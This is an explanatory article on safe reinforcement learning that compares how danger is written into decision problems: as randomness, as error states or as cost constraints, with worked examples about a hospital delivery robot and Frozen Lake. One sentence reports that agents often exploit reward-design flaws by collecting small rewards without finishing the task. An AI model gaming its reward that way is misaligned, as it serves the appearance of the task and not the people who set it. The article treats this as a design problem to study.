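# How safe reinforcement learning represents danger: randomness, error states and costs

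## The reinforcement learning problem and where danger can be written into it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its choices to increase the total reward. Researchers have applied the method to robots, self-driving cars, medical treatment and trading, where a bad action can injure someone or lose a lot of money. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch that deals with such harm. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as maximising expected reward in problems where the system must also perform reasonably or respect safety constraints during learning, deployment or both.

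That definition leaves open what "safe" means. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists several definitions from the literature: the agent never reaches a state that people have labelled unsafe, it acts as people want, or it can always get back from wherever it goes, so that its errors are reversible. A learning algorithm can use these ideas only after someone has put them into the problem it solves. An encoding is a way of writing a danger into a reinforcement learning problem.

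### A delivery robot as a decision problem

Suppose a robot carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to a ward. The usual model for such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state describes the situation at one moment, here the robot's position and whether it still has the medicines on board. The actions are the robot's possible moves, such as driving one metre forward or turning left. A transition probability, T(s, a, s′), is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. On a clean floor, "forward" might move the robot one metre ahead with probability 0.98 and leave it in place with probability 0.02. The reward, R(s, a, s′), is a number that the designer attaches to that transition. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything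 from the past that still matters, such as how far the battery has run down.

A policy is a rule that selects an action, or a distribution over actions, in each state. Each trip under a policy produces a series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their sum, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a later reward counts. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for delivery and 0 for everything else, and γ is 0.9. If it delivers with its fourth action, its return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. If it takes a longer route and delivers with its sixth, its return is 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.90.

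Because transitions are partly random, the same policy can produce different returns on different trips. The standard objective is therefore the expected return, the average over all possible trips weighted by their probabilities. (García and Fernández use the word "return" for this average itself. The two are worth keeping apart, since one terrible trip can disappear into an average.)

### What the expected return leaves out

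Suppose the six-step route is an empty service corridor, while the four-step route crosses a waiting room where the robot runs over people's feet. The return depends only on the series of rewards, and these include no penalty for running over feet, so the waiting room still yields 7.29 and the corridor 5.90. The policy with the highest expected return therefore goes through the waiting room every time, and a better learning algorithm would only find that policy sooner.

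Omissions like this occur in standard test tasks too. Gymnasium, a software library of such tasks, includes a small exercise called *Frozen Lake*, in which an agent has to cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for any other step, including a fall into a hole. A fall ends the run and the agent's chance of earning the 1, so an agent that is good at reaching the goal will also be fairly good at avoiding holes. But an agent that never reaches the goal gets a return of 0 whether it falls into a hole or stays on the ice.

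Including the harm in the reward partly helps. Suppose the hospital robot can take a route past the top of a staircase, where it falls on one trip in a hundred. A fall gives a return of −100, and the other 99 trips each give 10. A longer route always gives 8. Ignoring discounting, the staircase route averages 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so an agent that maximises expected return prefers it. García and Fernández call the expected return a risk-neutral criterion because it depends only on the mean of the distribution and ignores features such as the variance. They point out that maximising it does not necessarily prevent rare, large losses.

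If the designer raises the penalty for a fall above 190, the long way round has the higher average. But the robot's safety then depends on a number that sets how many deliveries one fall is worth, and the designer may never have thought about it in those terms.

### Three places for the danger

Danger can be represented in only a few parts of an MDP. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, a literature mapping of 72 papers, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) found that earlier researchers had tied risk to the randomness of the environment, to error states, or to cost functions and constraints. Each corresponds to a different part of the MDP.

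Danger can be represented as randomness in the transition probabilities. If the floor near the staircase is sometimes wet, the action "forward" has a small chance of sending the agent sliding down the stairs. The transition probabilities include the chance of this slide, and its severity is set by the reward. The designer then looks for a policy whose returns are good in the worst cases, or do not vary much, without marking the staircase as dangerous.

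The designer can write danger into the set of states by marking those that count as failure, such as "at the bottom of the stairs", as error states. A run ends when the robot enters one. The danger of a policy is the probability that a run ends in an error state, which is defined whether or not the reward includes a penalty for the fall. A hazard state is a milder version that does not end the run.

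The third option adds a cost signal to the plain MDP. This is a number, separate from the reward, that records harm at each step. The hospital might assign a cost of 1 to every contact with a person and allow an expected total of 0.02 per trip, or one contact in fifty deliveries on average. That allowance is the cost limit. An MDP with one or more such limits is a constrained MDP, which Gu and colleagues describe as a common model for safe reinforcement learning.

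A designer can represent danger in the reward alone by assigning a large negative number to failure. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues object that setting rewards takes laborious trial and error, and that agents often exploit flaws in the design by repeatedly collecting small rewards without finishing the task. A separate cost or constraint can stop some of this, but they concede that someone still has to make the hard decision about how much reward is worth how much risk.

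### A hole in a dry floor and in a slippery one

A maintenance hatch has been left open in a hospital corridor. The floor is dry, so every action has one certain result. A new robot may well drive into the hole because it has no experience of it. Once the robot has learned where the hatch is, it can steer round the hole on every later trip. The danger came from epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that is due to the agent's ignorance and that experience can reduce.

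Even if the robot knows the hatch's position to the millimetre and the exact probability of a skid, it can still slide in on a slippery floor. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and remains even when the agent knows the probabilities. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) explains the difference with a coin. Flipping it more often gives a better estimate of its bias, but the next flip is still just as random.

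*Frozen Lake* has a setting that turns slipping on or off. With slipping off, an agent that has learned the standard four-by-four map reaches the goal in six moves and never falls. With slipping on, each action moves the agent in the intended direction or to either side, with probability 1/3 each. One square on the map has a hole on its left and another on its right. An agent that aims up or down from there falls in two times out of three. Aiming at one of the holes lowers the chance to one in three, which is the best it can do. Every policy that can reach the goal carries some risk of a fall. The agent can avoid that risk by always aiming up from the start, since slips then only move it along the top row, but it never reaches the goal that way.

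Villalobos-Arias and colleagues define two kinds of risk. A domain risk is a set of bad transitions, each of which has a better alternative from the same state and the same action. It requires randomness, because an action with a certain result has no alternative transition. An exploration risk is a set of transitions that are undesirable and that the agent has not yet explored well enough. Each of these two conditions has a numerical threshold. A hole in a dry floor is only an exploration risk, which the agent can remove by learning, while a hole in a slippery floor is both kinds of risk. On their account, all dangers involve epistemic uncertainty at the start, because an agent begins with no knowledge of its environment, and some also involve aleatoric uncertainty.

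Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the agent can observe. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of someone who predicts how far cars travel on a motorway in a given time without measuring their speed. The distances look random, and more data of the same kind will not explain them, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the data also includes speed, the uncertainty becomes epistemic. A robot without a moisture sensor has the same problem with wet floors. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues would label this case differently, since they class uncertainty from factors the agent does not observe as epistemic. The label probably matters less than the remedy, since a moisture sensor might help this robot but more driving will not.

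### How García and Fernández sort the methods

The best-known classification of safe reinforcement learning, by García and Fernández, divides methods by what they change in the learning process. One branch contains all methods that change the optimisation criterion, the quantity the policy has to maximise, and García and Fernández divide these into four groups.

| Group | What the policy has to maximise | What stands for the danger |
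|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | The return in the least favourable case | The worst run, or the worst model among several that may be true |
| Risk-sensitive | Expected return adjusted for risk, with a parameter for the strength of the adjustment | Often the variance of the return, or the probability of an error state |
| Constrained | Expected return, among those policies that keep other quantities within bounds | Whatever the bounds apply to |
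| Other | Measures from finance, such as value at risk, a cut-off below which only a small share of results fall | The shape of the distribution of returns |

The worst-case group covers two kinds of uncertainty. García and Fernández call uncertainty "inherent" when the system itself is random, and "parameter" uncertainty when the designer or the agent does not know the transition probabilities exactly. Under parameter uncertainty, the policy has to do well under the most damaging set of probabilities still considered possible.

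These groups do not line up with the three encodings. Many risk-sensitive methods maximise

expected return − β × ω

where ω is a measure of risk and β is its weight. If ω is the variance of the return, the danger is randomness. If ω is the probability of ending in an error state, somebody has marked states as failures, and the formula otherwise looks the same. The choice has consequences. García and Fernández warn that a policy with a small variance can carry a large risk, and it is easy to see why: a robot that falls down the stairs at the same step of every trip has a return with no variance at all.

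The other branch keeps the criterion and changes exploration, the way the agent tries out actions while it learns. Ordinary exploration is partly random. A common rule, ε-greedy, takes the action that currently looks best but, with a small probability ε, picks one at random. For a model helicopter, one of the survey's running examples, this may cause repeated crashes. Some methods therefore use outside knowledge, by giving the agent a sensible starting point, deriving a policy from a teacher's demonstrations, or letting a teacher give advice during learning. Others use risk-directed exploration, in which a measure of risk, such as how unpredictable an action's results have been, affects which actions the agent tries.

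None of these methods protects the agent completely. A good starting point does not cover the unfamiliar states that the agent enters later, and demonstrations limit the agent to roughly what the teacher showed. Advice can come too late if the warning depends only on the current state. Risk-directed exploration has to learn its own measure of risk first, so it helps little in the early steps, when the agent knows least. Still, this branch addresses safety during learning. García and Fernández note that methods in the first branch mostly aim at a safe policy at the end of learning and are less concerned with the number of falls on the way there. Constrained methods are partly an exception, since they can confine exploration to policies that meet the constraints.

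### Who causes the harm, and who has to know of it

An MDP does not represent why something bad happens. The robot may slide down the stairs because the floor is wet, because its wheels are worn, or because a visitor has pushed it. If the probabilities are the same, all three cases give the same MDP, though the hospital would need to dry the floor, repair the wheels or speak to the visitor. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues argue more generally that cause and effect get lost when a designer turns a real problem into a reinforcement learning task. They therefore classify the source of a danger separately, as the agent itself, another actor such as a driver or a second robot, or the environment. They also suggest that designers ask, before training starts, whether the agent can carry out its actions as intended, whether its sensors are accurate, which situations it must avoid no matter what,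 and whether avoiding these matters more than reaching the goal. They admit that they do not yet have a sound method for profiling a task in this way.

García and Fernández argue that an agent in a high-risk environment cannot avoid every undesirable situation without outside knowledge, because an agent that explores at random has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad. To prevent that visit, a person has to know about the danger beforehand and find a way to tell the agent.

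Encodings of danger therefore differ in what the designer takes to be the cause of harm and in who must know about the harm beforehand. When danger is represented as randomness, the cause is chance. Nobody needs to list the dangerous states, but the designer must already have assigned every harm a penalty in the reward. Error states require a list of which states are dangerous. A cost signal requires a way to measure harm at each step and a decision about how much of it to tolerate.

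## Danger as an unlucky return: worst-case and risk-averse criteria

A designer who represents danger as randomness leaves the states and rewards unchanged but has the policy maximise a quantity that gives more weight to bad results than the expected return does. Researchers have proposed several such quantities, which can be compared using a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. Its mean is 9, so an agent that maximises expected return takes it over a guaranteed 8.

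### Heger's worst case

In *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Heger (1994) criticized the field for adopting the expected value without asking whether it suited the problem. He proposed the minimax criterion, which ranks policies by their worst possible outcome. García and Fernández reproduce his example of two policies. The first has an average return of 311 + 2γ and a worst return of 44 + 2γ, while the second always returns 310 + 2γ. The first policy is therefore better by 1 under expected return but worse by 266 under the minimax criterion.

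Heger also gave a learning rule, a variant of the standard algorithm Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it will get if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it computes a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The difference between target and estimate is the prediction error, and the agent moves its estimate a little way towards the target. Over many steps this produces an average. Heger's version, Q̂-learning, takes a minimum instead:

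Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) )

The estimate can fall but never rise, so it has to start high. Suppose the estimate for the gamble starts at 20. The first win lowers it to 10, and further wins leave it there. The first loss, which has a 65% chance of happening within ten plays, lowers it to 0 permanently. The agent never has to estimate a probability, which is convenient when the bad event is rare. But the estimate for a gamble that fails once in a million plays also drops to 0 after one failure, and a single faulty sensor reading can have the same effect.

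### The charge of excessive caution

García and Fernández call the minimax criterion too restrictive in general because it accounts for severe events so rare that they may never occur. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Mihatsch and Neuneier, 2002) makes the same criticism. In *Frozen Lake* with slipping turned on, for example, every policy has a worst return of 0, whether it heads for the goal or moves along the top row forever. The criterion therefore ranks all policies equally and gives the agent no reason to try for the goal.

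Chris Gaskett tested Q̂-learning in 2003 on a grid with a cliff and random movement. According to García and Fernández, he found that it was so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good, and the agent never reached the goal. He then tried a compromise in which the target mixes the values of the best and worst next actions. With equal weights, the agent was about as pessimistic as before, though it sometimes reached the goal. The compromise is also odd because it is pessimistic about the agent's own next action. The gamble has no next action, so the rule values it at 9 regardless of the weights.

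Heger's own answer was to ignore low returns whose probability is below a threshold α, which the designer picks. With α = 0.05 the gamble is still worth 0, because the loss has a probability of 0.1. With α = 0.2 the loss no longer counts and the gamble is worth 10, which is more than its mean. The threshold stops very unlikely losses from ruling out an action, but it makes the value jump from one extreme to the other as α changes, whereas exponential utility and the κ rule let the designer adjust caution gradually.

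### Exponential utility

More than twenty years before Heger's paper, Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, had worked out how to maximise the certainty equivalent of a policy. This is the sure payment that a decision maker with a given attitude to risk would accept in place of the uncertain return. In the notation now common in reinforcement learning it is

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

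where R is the return, E is the average over runs and log is the natural logarithm. A negative β gives caution and a positive β gives a taste for risk. As β approaches 0 the value approaches the mean. (Some authors write β with the opposite sign.) The quantity is also known as the entropic risk measure.

For the gamble at β = −0.5, a win gives exp(−5), or about 0.0067, and a loss gives exp(0) = 1. The average is 0.9 × 0.0067 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.106. Its logarithm is −2.244, and dividing by −0.5 gives 4.49. The loss has a one-in-ten probability but contributes 94% of the average.

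A designer who rescales the reward has to rescale β too, because the effect of β depends on the reward's units. If the gamble pays 100 instead of 10, its mean rises to 90, but its value at β = −0.5 rises only from 4.49 to 4.61.

Howard and Matheson assumed constant risk sensitivity, which means that adding 5 to both payoffs adds exactly 5 to the value of the gamble. What the agent has already earned therefore makes no difference to its next choice, and the value can be worked out one step at a time:

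Q(s, a) = r + (1/β) log E[exp(β Q(s′, a′))]

This works well when the designer knows the transition probabilities. It is much harder for an agent that learns from samples, because the logarithm has to be taken after averaging. If the agent applies the formula to each play separately, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, so each win counts as 10 and each loss as 0. The estimates then average 9, which is the ordinary mean with no allowance for risk. The agent can learn the average of exp(βR) instead, but those values can be extreme. A run that earns 500 points at β = −1 gives exp(−500), or about 10⁻²¹⁷, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that most neural networks use.

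Discounting causes another difficulty, which García and Fernández call "time-dependent optimal policies". Shrinking later rewards has the same effect as moving β towards 0. With γ = 0.9, an agent that plans for the same gamble twenty steps ahead in effect uses β = −0.06 and values it at 8.68 before discounting, so it may plan to accept later a gamble that it would refuse today. Without discounting, β stays the same throughout, which is one attraction of the total-reward problems that Su, Hau and colleagues (2025) study in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*.

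### The κ rule

Mihatsch and Neuneier wanted a method that works without a model. They leave the return as it is and change the prediction errors. The agent multiplies positive errors by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ before it updates its estimate, where κ lies between −1 and 1. Positive values of κ make the agent cautious.

Take κ = 0.5 and suppose the agent's estimate V for the gamble is 9. A win gives an error of +1, which the rule halves to +0.5. A loss gives an error of −9, which it enlarges to −13.5. Weighted by their probabilities these average 0.45 − 1.35 = −0.9, so the estimate drifts down. It settles where the two sides balance:

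0.9 × (1 − κ) × (10 − V) = 0.1 × (1 + κ) × V

V = 9(1 − κ) / (1 − 0.8κ)

At κ = 0.5 this is 7.5, and it falls to 0 as κ approaches 1. An ordinary average with a win probability of 0.75 would also give 7.5. Shen and colleagues (2014), in their own *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*, make the general point that applying a utility function to the prediction error in effect changes the transition probabilities as well as the rewards.

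| Caution | Exponential utility | Value of the gamble | κ rule | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | β → 0 | 9 | κ = 0 | 9 |
| Slight | β = −0.1 | 8.41 | κ = 0.25 | 8.44 |
| Moderate | β = −0.5 | 4.49 | κ = 0.5 | 7.50 |
| Strong | β = −2 | 1.15 | κ = 0.9 | 3.21 |
| Limit | β → −∞ | 0 | κ → 1 | 0 |

Unlike β, κ does not depend on the units of the reward. If the gamble pays 100, its value at κ = 0.5 is 75. Mihatsch and Neuneier also proved that their algorithms converge with probability one under the usual conditions. They had already used the rule to compute investment strategies for an artificial stock market in the conference paper *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Neuneier and Mihatsch, 1998).

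García and Fernández object that the distorted estimates hide the true long-term value of an action. An estimate of 7.5 might come from a guaranteed return of 7.5 or from a gamble with a mean of 9. Another problem arises if the agent plays the gamble a hundred times in one run, without discounting. The total then averages 900 with a standard deviation of 30. The κ rule at 0.5 values the run at 750, five standard deviations below the mean, and exponential utility at β = −0.5 values it at 449. Bad luck mostly averages out over a hundred plays, but both criteria apply the full penalty for risk at every play. So intermediate criteria can be too cautious as well, especially in long runs with many small risks.

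### Variance penalties

For β close to 0, exponential utility is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance. The gamble's mean and variance are both 9. At β = −0.1 the approximation gives 8.55, close to the exact 8.41, but at β = −0.5 it gives 6.75, far from the exact 4.49.

Many researchers penalise the variance of the return directly, often because variance is a familiar measure of risk in finance. The tutorial *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) lists four ways to do this. The policy can maximise the mean return while keeping the variance below a limit, or minimise the variance while keeping the mean above a limit. It can also maximise the mean minus a multiple of the variance, or the mean divided by the standard deviation, which investors call the Sharpe ratio.

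García and Fernández object that variance, as a measure of risk, can understate rare and very severe events and penalises good surprises as heavily as bad ones. The second problem arises with a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and 100 otherwise, which is never worse than a certain 10. Its mean is 19 and its variance is 729, so a criterion that subtracts a quarter of the variance from the mean scores it at about −163, far below the certain 10. Exponential utility at β = −0.5 values the gamble at 10.21 and correctly ranks it above the certain 10.

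Variance is also awkward to compute with. Policy iteration, a standard way to find good policies, improves the choice in each state, assuming that better values later mean better values now. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh point out that this holds for the mean but not for the variance. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. If one policy always earns 10 from the first state and 0 from the second, its variance is 0 in each state but 25 for the action. If another policy earns 4 or 6 with equal chances from either state, its variance is 1 in each state and 1 for the action, so it is worse than the first policy in both states but better overall. Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis showed in 2011 that optimising the mean minus the variance is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects an efficient method that covers every case.

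The Sharpe ratio did poorly in a portfolio test that García and Fernández describe. Dotan Di Castro and colleagues (2012) let agents choose between a safe asset and one that sometimes defaulted. The agent that maximised the ratio almost never bought the risky asset, and the researchers suggested other measures.

### An unlucky run and a wrong model

All these calculations assume that the gamble does pay out nine times in ten. Heger's worst case covers the runs that one known world can produce. But a designer usually has only a model of the world, estimated from noisy or scarce data, and the world may change while the robot is working.

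Robust MDPs address this. García and Fernández cite a 2005 paper by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui among the main works. The designer specifies an uncertainty set, P, which contains all the transition probabilities that might be true. The policy then has to maximise its average return under the least favourable of them:

max over policies π of the min over p in P of E[R], for policy π in model p

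Suppose the agent has won 90 of 100 plays and treats any win probability between 0.84 and 0.96, roughly a 95% confidence interval, as possible. The robust value of the gamble is then 8.4. After 900 wins in 1,000 plays, the interval narrows to between 0.88 and 0.92, and the value rises to 8.8. With unlimited data it reaches 9, the plain mean. A robust criterion of this kind guards only against epistemic uncertainty, so it gives no extra weight to the one loss in ten that remains. Heger's value, however, is 0 after the first loss and stays there.

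In practice the two concerns overlap. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) uses a known result that exponential utility is equivalent to a game against an imaginary opponent. The opponent can replace the true probabilities with worse ones, and it tries to minimize the mean payoff plus a penalty for the change. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution is from the true one, divided by the absolute value of β. For the gamble at β = −0.5, the opponent does best by cutting the win probability from 0.9 to 0.057. The mean payoff falls to 0.57, the penalty is 3.92, and the sum is again 4.49.

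So a designer can use a negative β either to guard against bad luck in a known environment or because they distrust the model. As data accumulates, an uncertainty set shrinks if the designer updates it, but β stays the same until someone changes it.

### Cart-pole with the wrong pole

Noorani and colleagues tested whether exponential utility protects an agent when the model is wrong. They modified two algorithms: REINFORCE, which adjusts the policy after each complete run, and an actor-critic method, which also learns value estimates and updates at every step. The test task was cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The agents trained for 2,000 runs with a pole of length 0.5, then faced poles between 0.2 and 0.8 long in 1,000 test runs. Each experiment used ten random seeds. Besides the average return, the researchers measured conditional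 value at risk (CVaR), here the average return over the worst tenth of runs.

With the original pole, the ordinary and modified agents had similar average returns. As the pole's length moved away from 0.5, the worst tenth of the ordinary REINFORCE agent's runs soon got much worse. The agent with β = −0.1 stayed stable over the widest range of lengths. The actor-critic agents with negative β also did best in their group. The ordinary actor-critic agent needed 5,000 training runs to perform about as well with the original pole as the modified ones.

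Caution is probably not the whole explanation, because the agents with a positive β, which should seek out risk, were also somewhat more robust than the ordinary ones. Noorani and colleagues suggest that optimism can speed up learning in some settings, and they also chose the learning rates by looking at the learning curves. Their theorem bounds the chance of a low return when the distribution of runs in the test is within a fixed KL divergence of the distribution in training. It does not cover the cart-pole test, because cart-pole has no random transitions. A pole of a different length therefore produces runs that have probability zero with the original pole, which makes the divergence infinite. The evidence for robustness here comes from the experiments, which are encouraging but small. The only other task was Acrobot, a simulated double pendulum, where caution made the actor-critic agent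 more robust to small changes in length. The networks had 16 hidden units for cart-pole and 64 for Acrobot.

### Entropic risk in 2026

In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) trained agents with different values of β on a ten-by-ten grid with a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −10 and ends the run, and with probability 0.2 the agent moves to a random neighbouring square. After 50,000 training runs, the agent with β = −1 took a longer path away from the cliff, and the agent with β = 1 took the shortest path along the edge. At β = −10 the estimated values exploded and the agent could not reach the goal, so this failure is at least partly numerical, although it looks like excessive caution.

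To fix this, they use a network that represents the logarithm of the exponential value, and they rescale and clip its updates. They tested β at −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1 on cart-pole. The new method found an optimal policy at all four settings, while the older way of learning the values found one at only a single setting.

They then tested the algorithm on Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant, three simulated bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The agent earned reward for speed in either direction, but part of the track added random noise to the reward at every step, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 (7 for Ant). Over ten random seeds, the new algorithm learned to spend little time in the noisy regions and earned average returns comparable to those of other risk-averse methods. It outperformed the actor-critic method of Noorani and colleagues on all three tasks. A method that penalises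 variation in the reward at each step performed about as well as the new algorithm overall but did worse on Ant.

This is good evidence that agents can now learn entropic risk on fairly complex control tasks, but weaker evidence about safety. The "danger" in these regions is noise that averages to zero and harms nobody, and the agent can avoid it by running the other way. A staircase on the only short route would be a harder test, because the agent would have to take a longer route to avoid it.

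Granados and Pacheco admit that their method may not be stable in every setting and that β needs tuning for each task. But Noorani and colleagues found that almost any small negative β worked on cart-pole.

### What the reward must already contain

To maximise expected return, the hospital robot takes the route past the staircase, which returns 8.9 on average, rather than the long route, which always returns 8. It takes the long route under the worst-case criterion, under the κ rule if κ is above about 0.29, and under exponential utility if β is below about −0.01. These criteria could identify the staircase as dangerous because the reward already included −100 for a fall and because falls were random.

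These criteria stop working if either condition is missing. The route over people's feet in the waiting room returns 7.29 on every trip, and the corridor always returns 5.90. The worst case, exponential utility and the κ rule therefore all rank the waiting room first, at any setting of β or κ. A penalty of more than about 1.39 per trip for going over people's feet would make the robot take the corridor. But because the harm happens on every trip, an agent that maximised expected return would then make the same choice.

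## Danger as a set of error states: the feed tank of Geibel and Wysotzki

A designer who wants the hospital robot to stop running over feet can mark "in contact with a person" as a failure and limit how often a trip ends that way. Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, studied MDPs that contain states he called fatal. He defined a policy's risk as the probability of entering one, and noted that most earlier work had used "risk" to mean the variance of the return. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, extended this idea and tested it on a tank in a chemical plant.

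### Risk as the probability of failure

In this encoding a run can end in two ways. It can reach an error state, one of a set Φ, or it can reach a harmless final state, one of a set Γ. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), which adopts the same definition, describes an error state as one where the agent's control ends with damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or anything outside it. The risk of a policy π from state s is

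ρ(s) = P(the run enters Φ, given that it starts in s and follows π)

The risk is 1 in an error state and 0 in a harmless final state. Everywhere else it depends on the policy.

Geibel and Wysotzki use the example of a chemical plant to explain why they keep this number separate from the return. Extreme temperatures or pressures may make the plant explode. The return measures the plant's yield, and they consider it inappropriate to include the cost of an explosion in it when human lives are at stake. A large negative reward for an explosion would usually keep the agent from causing one. But Alkaee Taleghan and Dietterich (2018) point out in *Efficient Exploration for Constrained MDPs* that such a penalty does not measure how probable the catastrophe is, or show whether any policy can keep that probability low.

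Geibel and Wysotzki therefore ask for the policy with the highest value, meaning expected return, among those whose risk is at most a threshold ω that the designer picks. Suppose the only error state for the hospital robot is the bottom of the stairs, and the reward is 10 for a delivery and 0 for everything else. The staircase route then has a value of 9.9 and a risk of 0.01, and the long route has a value of 8 and a risk of 0. The robot should take the staircase route if ω = 0.02 and the long route if ω = 0.005. The designer has to decide how often a fall is acceptable, but no longer has to decide how many deliveries a fall is worth.

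### Why the risk is also an expected cost

Reinforcement learning algorithms estimate expected sums, and Proposition 4.1 in the 2005 paper expresses a policy's risk, its probability of failure, as such a sum. If the cost signal is 1 when the run fails and 0 at every other step, and is not discounted, the policy's expected total cost equals its risk.

The proof is short. Let C be the total cost of one run. An error state ends the run, so the agent can pay the cost of 1 at most once. Therefore C = 1 if the run fails and C = 0 if it does not, and

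E[C] = 1 × P(failure) + 0 × P(no failure) = ρ

Both conditions matter. If the run went on after a failure, the agent could fail again and C could exceed 1. If the cost were discounted, a late failure would count for less than 1.

The agent can then learn risk in the same way as value. The risk in a state that does not end the run is the average risk of the states that may follow:

ρ(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) ρ(s′), summed over s′

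The result also makes the problem a constrained MDP, with ω as the cost limit. So an error state and a cost signal differ in what the designer has to specify, and an algorithm written for costs can handle both.

### Raising the weight on value

The algorithm keeps two estimates for each action in each state, one of value and one of risk, and selects the action with the highest

ξ × value − risk

where ξ ≥ 0 is a weight. With ξ = 0 the agent ignores value and learns the policy with the least risk. If even this policy exceeds ω, no policy meets the limit. Otherwise the algorithm raises ξ in small steps, lets the agent learn again at each setting, and stops when the risk exceeds ω. It then goes back to the last policy that met the limit.

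For the robot, the staircase route scores 9.9ξ − 0.01 and the long route scores 8ξ, so the staircase scores higher once ξ is above about 0.0053. At that point the risk jumps to 0.01. The algorithm returns the long route if ω is 0.005, because the risk exceeds it, but keeps the staircase if ω is 0.02.

Dividing the score by ξ gives value − risk/ξ, so 1/ξ acts as a failure penalty. At the switching point it is 190, the same penalty at which an ordinary agent with this reward would change routes. The algorithm in effect lowers this penalty from a very large value to the smallest that still keeps the risk below ω, the probability set by the designer.

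Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that a seemingly simpler rule may never settle on a policy. Under this rule, the agent picks, in each state, the action with the highest value among those whose estimated risk is below the limit. Their example is a row of four squares with a failure at the left end and a goal at the right. On the square next to the failure, the agent aims left or right and moves the way it aims with probability p. On the other middle square it has no choice, and it moves to the goal with probability 1 − p and back with probability p. The agent loses one point of reward with each move, so it prefers short runs, and failing is the quickest way to end one.

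Suppose p = 0.8 and the risk limit is 0.9. If the agent's policy is to aim right, aiming left just once gives a risk of 0.89. That is within the limit and shortens the run, so the agent switches to aiming left. But always aiming left has a risk of 0.95, which is over the limit, so the agent switches back. The risk estimates change with the policy, and the cycle repeats. A limit of 0.9 is unrealistically high, but the example has only one decision, which suggests that the problem can arise even in simple tasks. Geibel and Wysotzki avoid this loop because they compare the risk with ω only after the agent has learned with a given ξ.

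Their method can miss the best allowed route. Suppose a third route, down a ramp, has a value of 8.3 and a risk of 0.004. With ω = 0.005, it is the best route allowed. The algorithm never selects it, because the ramp beats the long route only when ξ is above 0.0133, and the staircase already beats both at much lower values of ξ. The search jumps from the long route to the staircase, whose risk is too high, and then returns to the long route.

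A robot that flipped a coin before each trip and took the staircase on heads would do better than one that always took the ramp, with a value of 8.95 and a risk of exactly 0.005. When the designer knows the transition probabilities, linear programming can find randomised policies like this one. Geibel (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, compared linear programming with the weighted method on 20 randomly generated MDPs of 2 to 50 states, with limits on accumulated cost. The two methods performed about equally well, and linear programming rarely produced a randomised policy. Geibel called this very surprising, and added that one can construct MDPs by hand on which linear programming does better. The choice between the staircase and the ramp is an example of such an MDP. Designers may still accept the lower value of a policy that doesn't randomise, since it is hard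 to defend letting a coin flip decide whether a robot goes near the stairs. Alkaee Taleghan and Dietterich, who work on conservation problems, avoid randomised policies because their stakeholders find them confusing.

### Convergence, and what discounting does to risk

If ξ is fixed and value and risk have the same discount factor, the score is the expected sum of a single signal, ξ × reward − cost. The agent then faces an ordinary MDP, so the usual convergence proof for Q-learning applies. This argument fails if the discount factors differ. Geibel's 2001 version discounts value but not risk, and finding the best fixed, non-random policy is then NP-complete, as Alkaee Taleghan and Dietterich note. In either case, the search over ξ is a heuristic, with no guarantee that the final policy is close to the best one allowed.

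Using one discount factor below 1 for both restores the convergence proof but changes what the limit means. A failure k steps ahead then counts as γᵏ instead of 1, so the discounted figure understates the risk. Consider a robot that has a 1% chance of failing at each step and never stops working. It will fail eventually, so its true risk is 1. With γ = 0.95 its discounted risk is

0.01 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.17

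and the robot would pass a limit of 0.2. Lee and colleagues accordingly insist that a safety probability must not be discounted, even when the reward is.

Discounting can also change behaviour, since an agent can lower its discounted risk by delaying a failure without making it less likely. Alkaee Taleghan and Dietterich found that, on a small grid with two catastrophic squares, the policy with the least discounted risk moved towards the goal more slowly than the policy with the least true risk.

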